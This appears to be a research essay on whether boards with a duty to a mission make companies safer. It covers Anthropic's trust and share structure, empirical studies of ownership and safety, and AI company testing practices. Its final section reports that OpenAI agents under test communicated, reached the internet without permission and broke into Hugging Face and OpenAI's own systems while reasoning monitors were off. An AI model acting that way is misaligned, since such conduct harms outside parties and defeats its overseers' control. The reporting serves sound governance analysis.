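Fried and Reiter explain that Hershey's trustees and the Danish foundation behind Novo Nordisk want much the same thing as other stockholders. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who gave up profit for another cause. The Danish foundation's purposes are to give Novo Nordisk a stable base and to support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian work. Most of these purposes depend on money from the company.

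Owners like these can still make a company more patient. A foundation that intends to keep control for generations has little reason to fear a takeover bid, so its directors can pay for precautions that protect the business over decades. But in the $400 billion example, a trust with a duty to fund a school would oppose the delay, as any other stockholder would. The lack of conflict at Hershey and Novo Nordisk is therefore not evidence that a foundation could make investors accept large losses to protect the public.

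Other companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. The Mozilla Foundation wholly owns its software company, and a trust and a nonprofit own the clothing company Patagonia. An AI developer could hardly do the same because it needs too much capital. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Anthropic's trust before the flotation

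Anthropic tried to take money from outside investors while setting up a body that could resist them. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, including Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures", when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

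Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect directors but gives it no share of the profits. It could elect one of five directors at first, and four of seven by early 2026. The trustees cannot veto a product. They influence the company by choosing directors, who owe the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who must ignore profit when they decide safety questions, Anthropic's may always consider it.

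The trust's majority was weaker than it looked. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter describe, some decisions could require the consent of either a director elected by investors or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they would have needed a fifth vote. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a new charter in September 2026 dropped this rule, although a private agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

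The trust's majority weakened further when Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so for more than four months its directors could not outvote the others by themselves. They held three of six votes, and Anthropic's chief executive can break a tie. Outsiders also could not be sure which directors the trust had elected. In April, Fried and Reiter listed the co-founder Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's choices, but in October loops inferred that common stockholders had elected her and that the trust had elected Chris Liddell.

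Investors could also get rid of the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". The required majority would grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not reveal its required size.

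Fried and Reiter call this clause a kill switch. They think it helps explain why Anthropic had avoided a public crisis, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid provoking them without good reason. A critical forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cites the same clause as a reason to doubt that the trust has any real power. Both could be right, since a threat that discourages foolish decisions can also discourage justified ones. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is truly in danger, but investors and trustees may disagree about when that is.

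### Who can overrule the trust now?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including votes for the other directors | None |
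| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust still elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' company can choose the other three. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the sale that the extra votes would help protect the founders against pressure from outside stockholders.

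The founders have far more votes than their shares alone would give them. Figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, and that together they own about a tenth. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

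People inside Anthropic now appear to hold most of the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

Investors who buy Class A shares have little hope of using the 2023 failsafe on their own. According to the prospectus, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote. As far as loops could tell, the failsafe was never in the company's charter, so it was presumably in the trust's own agreement, which was private. Even if the clause survives there, outside investors would need the founders' support to use it, unless the agreement counts shares in a way that excludes the founders' special votes.

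The change weakens one of the reasons Fried and Reiter gave in May for thinking Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI. The people who can now overrule the trust resemble those who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but they may not need to threaten to resign. Founders and staff who care about safety could use this power to protect a cautious policy from careless trustees, or to overrule trustees who wanted to stop a product that the founders and staff believed in. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but they may still have influence because Anthropic needs suppliers of computing power.

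At the time of the prospectus, one of the trust's five seats was empty. The four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, so the directors could insist on making that decision, but only if they heard about the danger in time.

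### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter admit that their sample is small. Only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. But successful uses of the same power attract much less attention. The directors at Ben & Jerry's say they saved a factory in 2008, and few people outside the company noticed. Kolter said that OpenAI's safety committee met no pushback when it asked for its two delays. A list of public crises will therefore make guardians look less effective than they are.

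Companies without guardians have crises too. Uber's investor Benchmark, for example, started a very public fight by suing the company's founder. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused the trouble at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, but researchers would have to compare many similar companies with and without guardians to show that guardians make such fights more likely.

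It is even harder to tell whether an unused power has had any effect, because outsiders see nothing happen. Anthropic may have avoided a crisis because its trustees feared the kill switch, but it was also a young company whose directors and founders may have agreed. Fried and Reiter concede that they do not know the reason. A guardian's power can also deter people, since managers may never propose a reckless release if they expect the board to refuse it.

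Despite their account of 2023, Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will endanger investors in the short run. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do the public less good, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The directors may also want the nonprofit's shares to gain value so that it has more to give away. These are mostly reasons to expect the directors to restrain OpenAI too little. Fried and Reiter think the danger of too much restraint will grow over the long run, as new directors replace the current ones and circumstances change.

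The cases show that guardians can damage their own cause, apparently by acting without the cooperation they need. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had not secured Unilever's agreement to respect a decision about a business Unilever controlled, and OpenAI's directors had not secured the cooperation of employees who were ready to leave. The same guardians might succeed with smaller decisions, because investors and staff give up much less when a board requests another month of testing for a model than when they lose a chief executive.

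### A better test

The most informative case would be an open disagreement at Anthropic over a profitable model. Suppose the directors elected by the trust voted to delay the model for six months because of a specific danger, and the founders disagreed. If the founders and employees accepted the delay, and most of the staff stayed, that would be strong evidence that guardians can protect the public at investors' expense. If they overruled the trust, that would be the clearest example yet of money and staff deciding the outcome. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could probably survive such a delay without new investors. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which would make a long pause expensive.

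Publishing more documents could answer some of the questions sooner. Anthropic could publish the trust's full agreement and a plain account of who can amend it and by what majority. OpenAI could publish the full report of the review into Altman's dismissal, including any evidence that he had withheld information about safety from the board. If the directors knew about a particular danger and tried to stop it, the case would be a real test of a board that put safety before its investors. If not, Ben & Jerry's would be the only clear example of a board that defied investors for a mission, and that dispute had nothing to do with safety.

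## Evidence from hospitals, factories, airlines and reactors

Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are too few to show how ownership usually affects safety. In other industries, thousands of nursing homes, factories and power plants have changed hands while regulators recorded deaths and injuries.

Studies of these industries measure the effects of different causes. Suppose a nursing home cuts its night shift from two aides to one. The cut is an effect of legal form if it happened because a charity sold the home to a company, whose owners can keep the savings. It is an effect of investor pressure if the home was already for-profit, but a family sold it to a fund that wants a high return within five years. It is an effect of a cash shortage if nobody sold the home, but its owners owe so much interest that they cannot afford the second aide.

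The patients are equally badly off in each case, but only the charity's sale would support the argument that a board must owe its duty to a mission. A nonprofit that runs out of money may also let the aide go, and a company with plenty of cash and owners willing to wait for returns may keep her.

### Nursing homes and hospitals under new investors

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, followed 4.2 million patients who went from hospital to an American nursing home. All were on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the for-profit homes in the data through 128 deals. These firms buy mainly with borrowed money and usually sell within three to seven years, so they have more to gain from a fast rise in profits than a family that plans to keep its nursing home.

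A before-and-after comparison shows little harm, but it could hide worse care. About 18% of patients died during their stay or in the following 90 days. After a purchase, this share rose by 0.3 percentage points more than at other for-profit homes in the same area. The purchased homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, fewer of whom had dementia or depression, which should have reduced deaths.

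The researchers dealt with this by comparing patients who lived at different distances from a private equity home. Patients usually choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm should be unrelated to how ill they are. Among patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived relatively far away. If the closer group's death rate were 0.4 percentage points higher and the groups were otherwise alike, the extra 20% who used private equity homes would account for the whole difference. Those homes would then have raised these patients' risk of death by 0.4 ÷ 0.20, or 2 percentage points.

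The full calculation, which also adjusts for differences between homes, areas and years, gives an increase of 1.95 points, or 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points). If this applies to every patient in these homes, it implies about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years. The version Gupta and colleagues published in a finance journal in 2024 keeps the 11% estimate.

The main threat to this result is that distance may not sort patients at random. The closer and more distant groups had almost the same average age and illnesses, which is reassuring. But the estimate rose to 2.85 points when the researchers did not adjust for those characteristics, and if sorting were random, the adjustment should have made little difference. The change is modest given the uncertainty in both figures, but the true effect could be somewhat smaller than 11%. The researchers also repeated the analysis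 as if each purchase had happened three years earlier and found no effect on deaths, so the homes do not seem to have been getting more dangerous before they were bought.

Staffing may explain part of the increase. Nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move about, spent 3% less time on each patient after a purchase, although registered nurses, who have more training, spent more. Deaths rose by a larger percentage among healthier patients, who may depend more on the assistants' attention.

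The study found that interest payments more than tripled and that quality declined mainly in homes with larger liabilities. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare had to pay rent on homes it had owned. It entered bankruptcy in 2018. A debt-funded purchase both increases investor pressure and leaves the home short of cash, so the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

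*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 662,095 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the purchased ones. This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the acquisitions.

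In the three years after a purchase, harm to patients in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison hospitals. Such harm is uncommon, so the increase amounts to 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes inserted into a large vein) rose by 37.7%, even though the purchased hospitals inserted fewer lines.

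Deaths inside the purchased hospitals decreased slightly, but these hospitals were treating younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Younger patients should also have fewer falls, so the change in patients probably doesn't explain the extra harm. A more serious problem is that the figures come from billing records. If a new owner made staff record complications more thoroughly, its hospital would look more dangerous even if it were just as safe as before. According to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*, the researchers suspect that staff cuts caused the harm, because private equity firms have reduced staffing at other hospitals they bought.

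### Does the nonprofit form itself help?

Gupta and colleagues excluded nonprofit homes, so they compared only different kinds of for-profit owner. The largest body of evidence on legal form is a 2009 review by Comondore and colleagues of 82 studies of nursing homes. All statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results. On average, nonprofit homes had more or better-qualified staff, and fewer of their patients had pressure sores.

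Many of those studies compared existing homes, and nonprofits may attract patients who are easier to care for. Grabowski and colleagues addressed this problem in 2013 with the same distance method that Gupta and colleagues later used. They found that patients who went to a nonprofit home after leaving hospital were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days and recovered more of their mobility. This is better evidence that legal form matters, and it matches the prediction of Glaeser and Shleifer's nursery model for a service whose quality customers cannot check.

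Nonprofit hospitals can respond to financial incentives much as for-profit hospitals do. In the 1990s California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. The economist Mark Duggan reported in 2000 that private nonprofit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones, by attracting the more profitable of these patients away from public hospitals. Public hospitals responded much less, because local governments could offset any gain by cutting their own funding.

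Duggan measured how hospitals responded to a payment but did not measure patient injuries. A nonprofit could pursue revenue and still refuse to cut spending on infection control. Still, his result is evidence against assuming that directors with a duty to a mission care little about money.

### Buyouts that made workplaces safer

Private equity firms had the opposite effect on the safety of many workers. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. It compared 395 workplaces at 114 of these companies with similar-sized workplaces in the same industries, over the four years before and after each buyout.

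Before the buyouts, the purchased workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 workers. Afterward, the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the other workplaces, depending on the calculation, or 11% to 15% of the starting rate. The smaller estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 injuries, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement appeared in the second year, by which time the new owners could have changed how people worked.

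Government inspectors who arrived without warning also became less likely to find serious safety violations at the purchased workplaces. This evidence doesn't depend on the companies' own injury reports, which could fall if a new owner discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The companies cut jobs mainly at their safer sites, where more people probably worked in offices, rather than simply closing their most dangerous ones.

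Managers told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely, and that some had set an explicit goal of reducing injuries. But the researchers found no link between the size of the improvement and visible changes to the board, such as a new chair or directors from the private equity firm. Investors may have improved safety here, but apparently not just by taking board seats.

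The private equity firms may have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway, and the sample includes only workplaces that the government happened to survey both before and after the buyout. These weaknesses don't obviously explain why injuries fell at the purchased workplaces in all four broad industry groups studied, although the estimates for manufacturing and transport were too imprecise to be convincing on their own.

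Injuries did not clearly fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was much smaller, with 108 workplaces. Among listed companies that were bought out, injuries fell more at those that many analysts had followed and whose shares fast-trading investors had held. The benefit may therefore have come from leaving the stock market rather than from the new owners' skill. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but other studies of listed companies give it some support.

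### The pressure of a profit forecast

Financial analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply when its profits fall short. eBay's shares lost 22% of their value after it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. Accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel describe their research on the pressure to meet forecasts in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

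A study of earnings forecasts and workplace safety used government records of injuries serious enough to need medical treatment or time off work. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the study focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, since managers who barely reach a target are more likely to have strained to reach it. Injury rates at these companies were roughly 12% higher than at others. The comparison group included both companies that had clearly missed their forecasts and companies that had comfortably beaten them, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. This makes a shortage of money a less likely explanation, because companies that missed badly should have been at least as short of it.

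Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. They were also higher where each worker produced more. This second finding points to the study's main weakness, which is that a rush of orders could make people work longer hours and so raise both profits and injuries, even if no manager had thought about the forecast. Like the link between stock options and product recalls, this is a correlation between things companies partly choose.

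Coal mines pass between listed and private owners, so they allow a closer look at how the stock market affects safety. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety deteriorated sharply under listed companies, mostly in the mines where productivity rose fastest. They suggest that stockholders of a listed company know less about what managers are doing, and that private owners have closer ties to the towns where the miners live. Both kinds of owner want a profit, so a nonprofit's legal duty to its mission cannot explain the difference.

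Scrutiny from stock analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions and the company's own governance are weak. Managers of companies with more analysts were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. The link might instead exist because analysts prefer to follow better-run companies. The two findings about analysts can both be true, because an analyst who asks why injuries have risen helps workers even if the same analyst's profit forecast tempts a manager to postpone repairs.

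### When the money runs short

Safety spending comes before any savings, so a company that badly needs cash may put off replacing worn equipment even if the replacement would pay for itself within a few years. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined this using 43,721 annual injury records from workplaces of 2,251 listed American companies.

In one study, the same workplaces had more injuries after their parent company's debt had risen. An increase in debt equal to about 22% of the company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. Injuries had no such link with later increases in debt, so they probably weren't causing the borrowing, but bad management could still have caused both.

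To get closer to establishing cause and effect, the researchers looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to be due struggled to replace them. And from 2002 to 2009, large swings in the price of oil changed the income of oil companies, some of which also owned workplaces unrelated to oil.

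Injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it. The researchers expressed each result as the effect of the same size of change in cash flow, one standard deviation, which was about 15% of a company's assets in their sample.

| Event | Estimated change in injuries for the same change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax break on foreign profits, 2004 | 8.7% | Loses statistical significance in one of two models when the comparison is within industries |
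| Loans due in the financial crisis | 11.9% | Injuries in the two groups were already following different trends |
| Oil price swings | 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces from 19 companies |

Each of these estimates would be fragile on its own, and Cohn and Wardlaw caution that their conversion of the estimates to a common size is rough. But the three events affected largely different companies, and it is hard to think of one hidden factor that would produce the same pattern in all of them. Together, the estimates are good evidence that a shortage of cash makes workplaces more dangerous even when the owners and legal form stay the same.

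Injuries also seem to cost stockholders money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, through lost work, lower productivity and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. They warn readers not to rely on the exact figure. If it is roughly right, some of the companies that cut safety spending hurt their investors as well as their workers.

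Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This is weaker evidence of causation than the three cash events, because an accident can reduce profits and a badly run airline may be both unprofitable and unsafe.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal.

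In Madsen's study, airlines far below their goals were not the most dangerous, which suggests that a shortage of cash does not fully explain the danger. The result looks more like Caskey and Ozel's, in which the danger is greatest when managers are close enough to a target to think they can reach it with one more saving. Madsen's and Rose's airline studies cover mostly different periods, and the government controlled fares for most of the period Rose studied. Cash shortages may have mattered more then and targets may matter more now, but neither study can establish that.

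### Reactors that earn nothing when they stop

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that several measures of safety improved at American nuclear reactors after electricity reform gave them a stronger profit motive, although many people had expected safety to suffer. From the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government regulated sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that the sold reactors also generated more electricity.

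*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* attributes this result to the good reason managers in a competitive market have to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that has to shut down stops earning money, but its owner still has to pay staff and lenders. Maintenance that prevents an emergency therefore also protects revenue.

The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examines a common measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns, and corrects several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. The effect of the sales shrinks considerably after these corrections, and it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make emergency shutdowns more common.

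The buyers often ran several reactors, so their experience might explain any improvement. Emergency shutdowns are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because each one means that something went wrong and that the protective system worked. An owner who loses money during a shutdown has a reason to prevent faults, but may also be tempted to keep the reactor running when it would be wiser to stop.

### Where the pursuit of profit does most harm

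These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of profit depends on who notices poor safety and who loses money because of it. In nursing homes, patients are frail, often choose the nearest home, and seem to take little notice of published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues report that government programmes provide about 75% of a typical home's revenue, at a fixed daily rate that doesn't depend on quality. A home that spends less on aides therefore receives the same payment for each patient and may not lose any patients.

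Restaurants can lose business over poor hygiene, because health inspectors publish what they find and customers can easily eat somewhere else. Cohn and colleagues cite research by Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity firms bought them. Factory owners also pay for injuries through lost production and compensation, and reactor owners lose revenue whenever a fault stops the plant.

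It would be easy to invent such a pattern after seeing the results, because industries differ in so many ways. Comparisons within one industry are a better test, and several support the pattern:

- Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at nursing homes that received an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare.
- Other researchers whom they cite found that nurse staffing rose after private equity purchases where homes faced many competitors, but fell where they faced few.
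- In Caskey and Ozel's study, profit forecasts had a weaker link with injuries in industries with strong unions, and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation.
- The link was also weaker at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Other results fit less well. A study of five nursing home chains in Ohio, also using distance, found little evidence that private equity had reduced the quality of care, though it did not examine deaths. Federal inspectors visit coal mines regularly, yet mine safety deteriorated under listed owners. Hospitals are heavily regulated too, and private equity purchases were still associated with more infections. Inspectors can check whether a hospital has a policy on cleaning central lines much more easily than whether nurses follow it.

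The table groups the main studies by the type of change they examined. None of these changes was purely a switch from nonprofit to for-profit ownership, so most of this evidence concerns investors and money rather than directors' legal duties.

| What changed | Likely cause at work | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Private equity bought for-profit nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Investor pressure and more debt | 11% more deaths |
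| Private equity bought hospitals (Kannan and colleagues) | Mainly investor pressure, perhaps with more debt | 25% more falls, infections and similar harm |
| Private equity bought listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | A different kind of investor pressure, with more debt | 11% to 15% fewer injuries |
| A company's debt rose (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Shortage of cash | 5.6% more injuries |
| Utilities sold reactors into competitive markets (Hausman) | A stronger reward for keeping the plant running | No worse, perhaps better |

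Debt looks harmful to safety in nearly every setting. Even in the buyouts that reduced injuries, the improvement seemed smaller where the new owners had borrowed more, although Cohn and colleagues had data on borrowing for only some of the companies. Investor pressure has a less consistent effect, since it can push managers either to prevent accidents that cost the owners money or to spend less on care that nobody can see.

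### Rare and enormous accidents

Most of the harm in these studies was common enough to measure. Nearly one in five nursing home patients died within the period Gupta and colleagues studied, and the factories had several injuries a year for every 100 workers. Very large accidents are so rare that the same methods could easily miss a serious increase in their risk.

Suppose 50 reactors change hands, and researchers follow each one for ten years. If the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, the researchers have about a 95% chance of seeing none. If the new owners double the risk, that chance falls to about 90%. The researchers would therefore very probably record zero accidents whether the sales had doubled the risk or left it unchanged.

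Researchers have to study smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns, and hope that these reveal something about larger ones. Sometimes they do, since poor maintenance can cause both a broken finger and an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, so a company can be under pressure to cut costs even when it isn't short of cash.

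But BP's case also shows that small accidents can be a misleading guide to the risk of large ones. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Handrails and protective gloves reduce ordinary injuries without making an explosion any less likely. A board that follows only the injury rate could reward managers for improving it while a much greater danger remains.

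An employer can expect to pay for most ordinary injuries but, like the $400 billion company in the earlier example, not for the largest accidents. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined safety incentives under the Price-Anderson Act. The act then required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of cover for an accident and limited what their owners would owe beyond that amount.

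In these studies, almost everyone who was hurt was a patient or employee of the organisation responsible, so the results are a weaker guide to harm that falls on outsiders.

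## Evidence from AI companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The break-in harmed Hugging Face even though it had no part in the test. Such cases are too few for a statistical study, but AI companies have left a record of what they tested, promised and disclosed while competing with one another.

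Some of this evidence is more reliable than the rest. Published policies and regulatory filings show what a company did, but seldom why. People give reasons in sworn testimony and on-the-record statements, but they have an interest in making those reasons sound good. Press reports based on unnamed staff can reveal pressure that companies would not put in writing, but outsiders cannot check them. Claims that a company acted for financial reasons are usually inferences.

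### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a later and more capable model, had less than a week. In 2024 the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

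Both accounts are press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI said that it had automated many of its tests, and that the GPT-4o launch was stressful but the company did not cut corners. The reports are fairly good evidence that testing became faster, but weaker evidence that it became worse, because a computer can now run in a day some checks that once took people weeks.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, but ordinary corporations hurried too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, although it had promised governments the year before to be open about its testing. Google said the first release was experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a safety document until August. These dates show when the companies published their results, but not how long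 they tested.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Written safety policies are firmer evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish lists of dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards each ability would require. All three have made some of those safeguards depend on what other companies do.

| Company and date | Legal form at the time | Change or clause | Reason given |
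|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Part of an ordinary for-profit corporation | Presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry | One company's safeguards protect society only if others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Business controlled by a nonprofit | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival's release may already have changed the overall risk |
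| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards | Stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's change was larger, because the promise to stop had been the centre of its policy since 2023. Anthropic replaced that promise with a description of what it would do alone, recommendations for the whole industry, and a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

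All three decisions are documented, and the companies gave much the same reason for them despite having three different legal forms. A board devoted to humanity could honestly accept that reason, since a careful company that stops may only hand the market to a careless one. The reason is also very convenient, because a company can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

OpenAI made other changes in April 2025 that had less to do with rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that its framework no longer covered persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

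In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's original framework. The original requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of ability, to work with outside testers, and to apply its rules to models that only its staff use. The new document does not require OpenAI to stop, says only that the company "may" seek outside input, and mostly covers models released to customers.

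SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce. This explanation is an inference, but the same incentive would apply to a nonprofit. OpenAI has also kept the stricter framework, so its practice may not have weakened.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen say it was structured this way partly because of concern about AI safety. In August 2025 CNBC reported from state records that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change, and Musk had by then sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

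xAI's decision to give up its benefit corporation status is documented, but the company gave no public reason for it. xAI had released very few models before the change in May 2024, so comparing its conduct before and after would show little. The episode is better evidence that the owners of a benefit corporation can give up the status if nobody outside their control can stop them.

BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece, calls the use of public benefit corporations in AI "ethics-washing". The charge fits xAI better than Anthropic or OpenAI, because Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose directors and OpenAI gave that power to a nonprofit.

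### The warnings before July's break-in

OpenAI's July incident is unusually well documented because the company published a technical report on it and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated.

The warnings began in May. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. A team noticed that the agents were exchanging messages and that some had reached the internet without permission, but it did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the employees on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed this kind of testing three days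 later.

The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It realised this only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's agents were getting into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

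OpenAI's directors must make safety decisions solely to serve the mission, but the people who decided to continue in June were employees on shift, and outsiders still do not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. A strict duty on directors does little if warnings don't get past employees several levels below them, as allegedly happened at Blue Bell.

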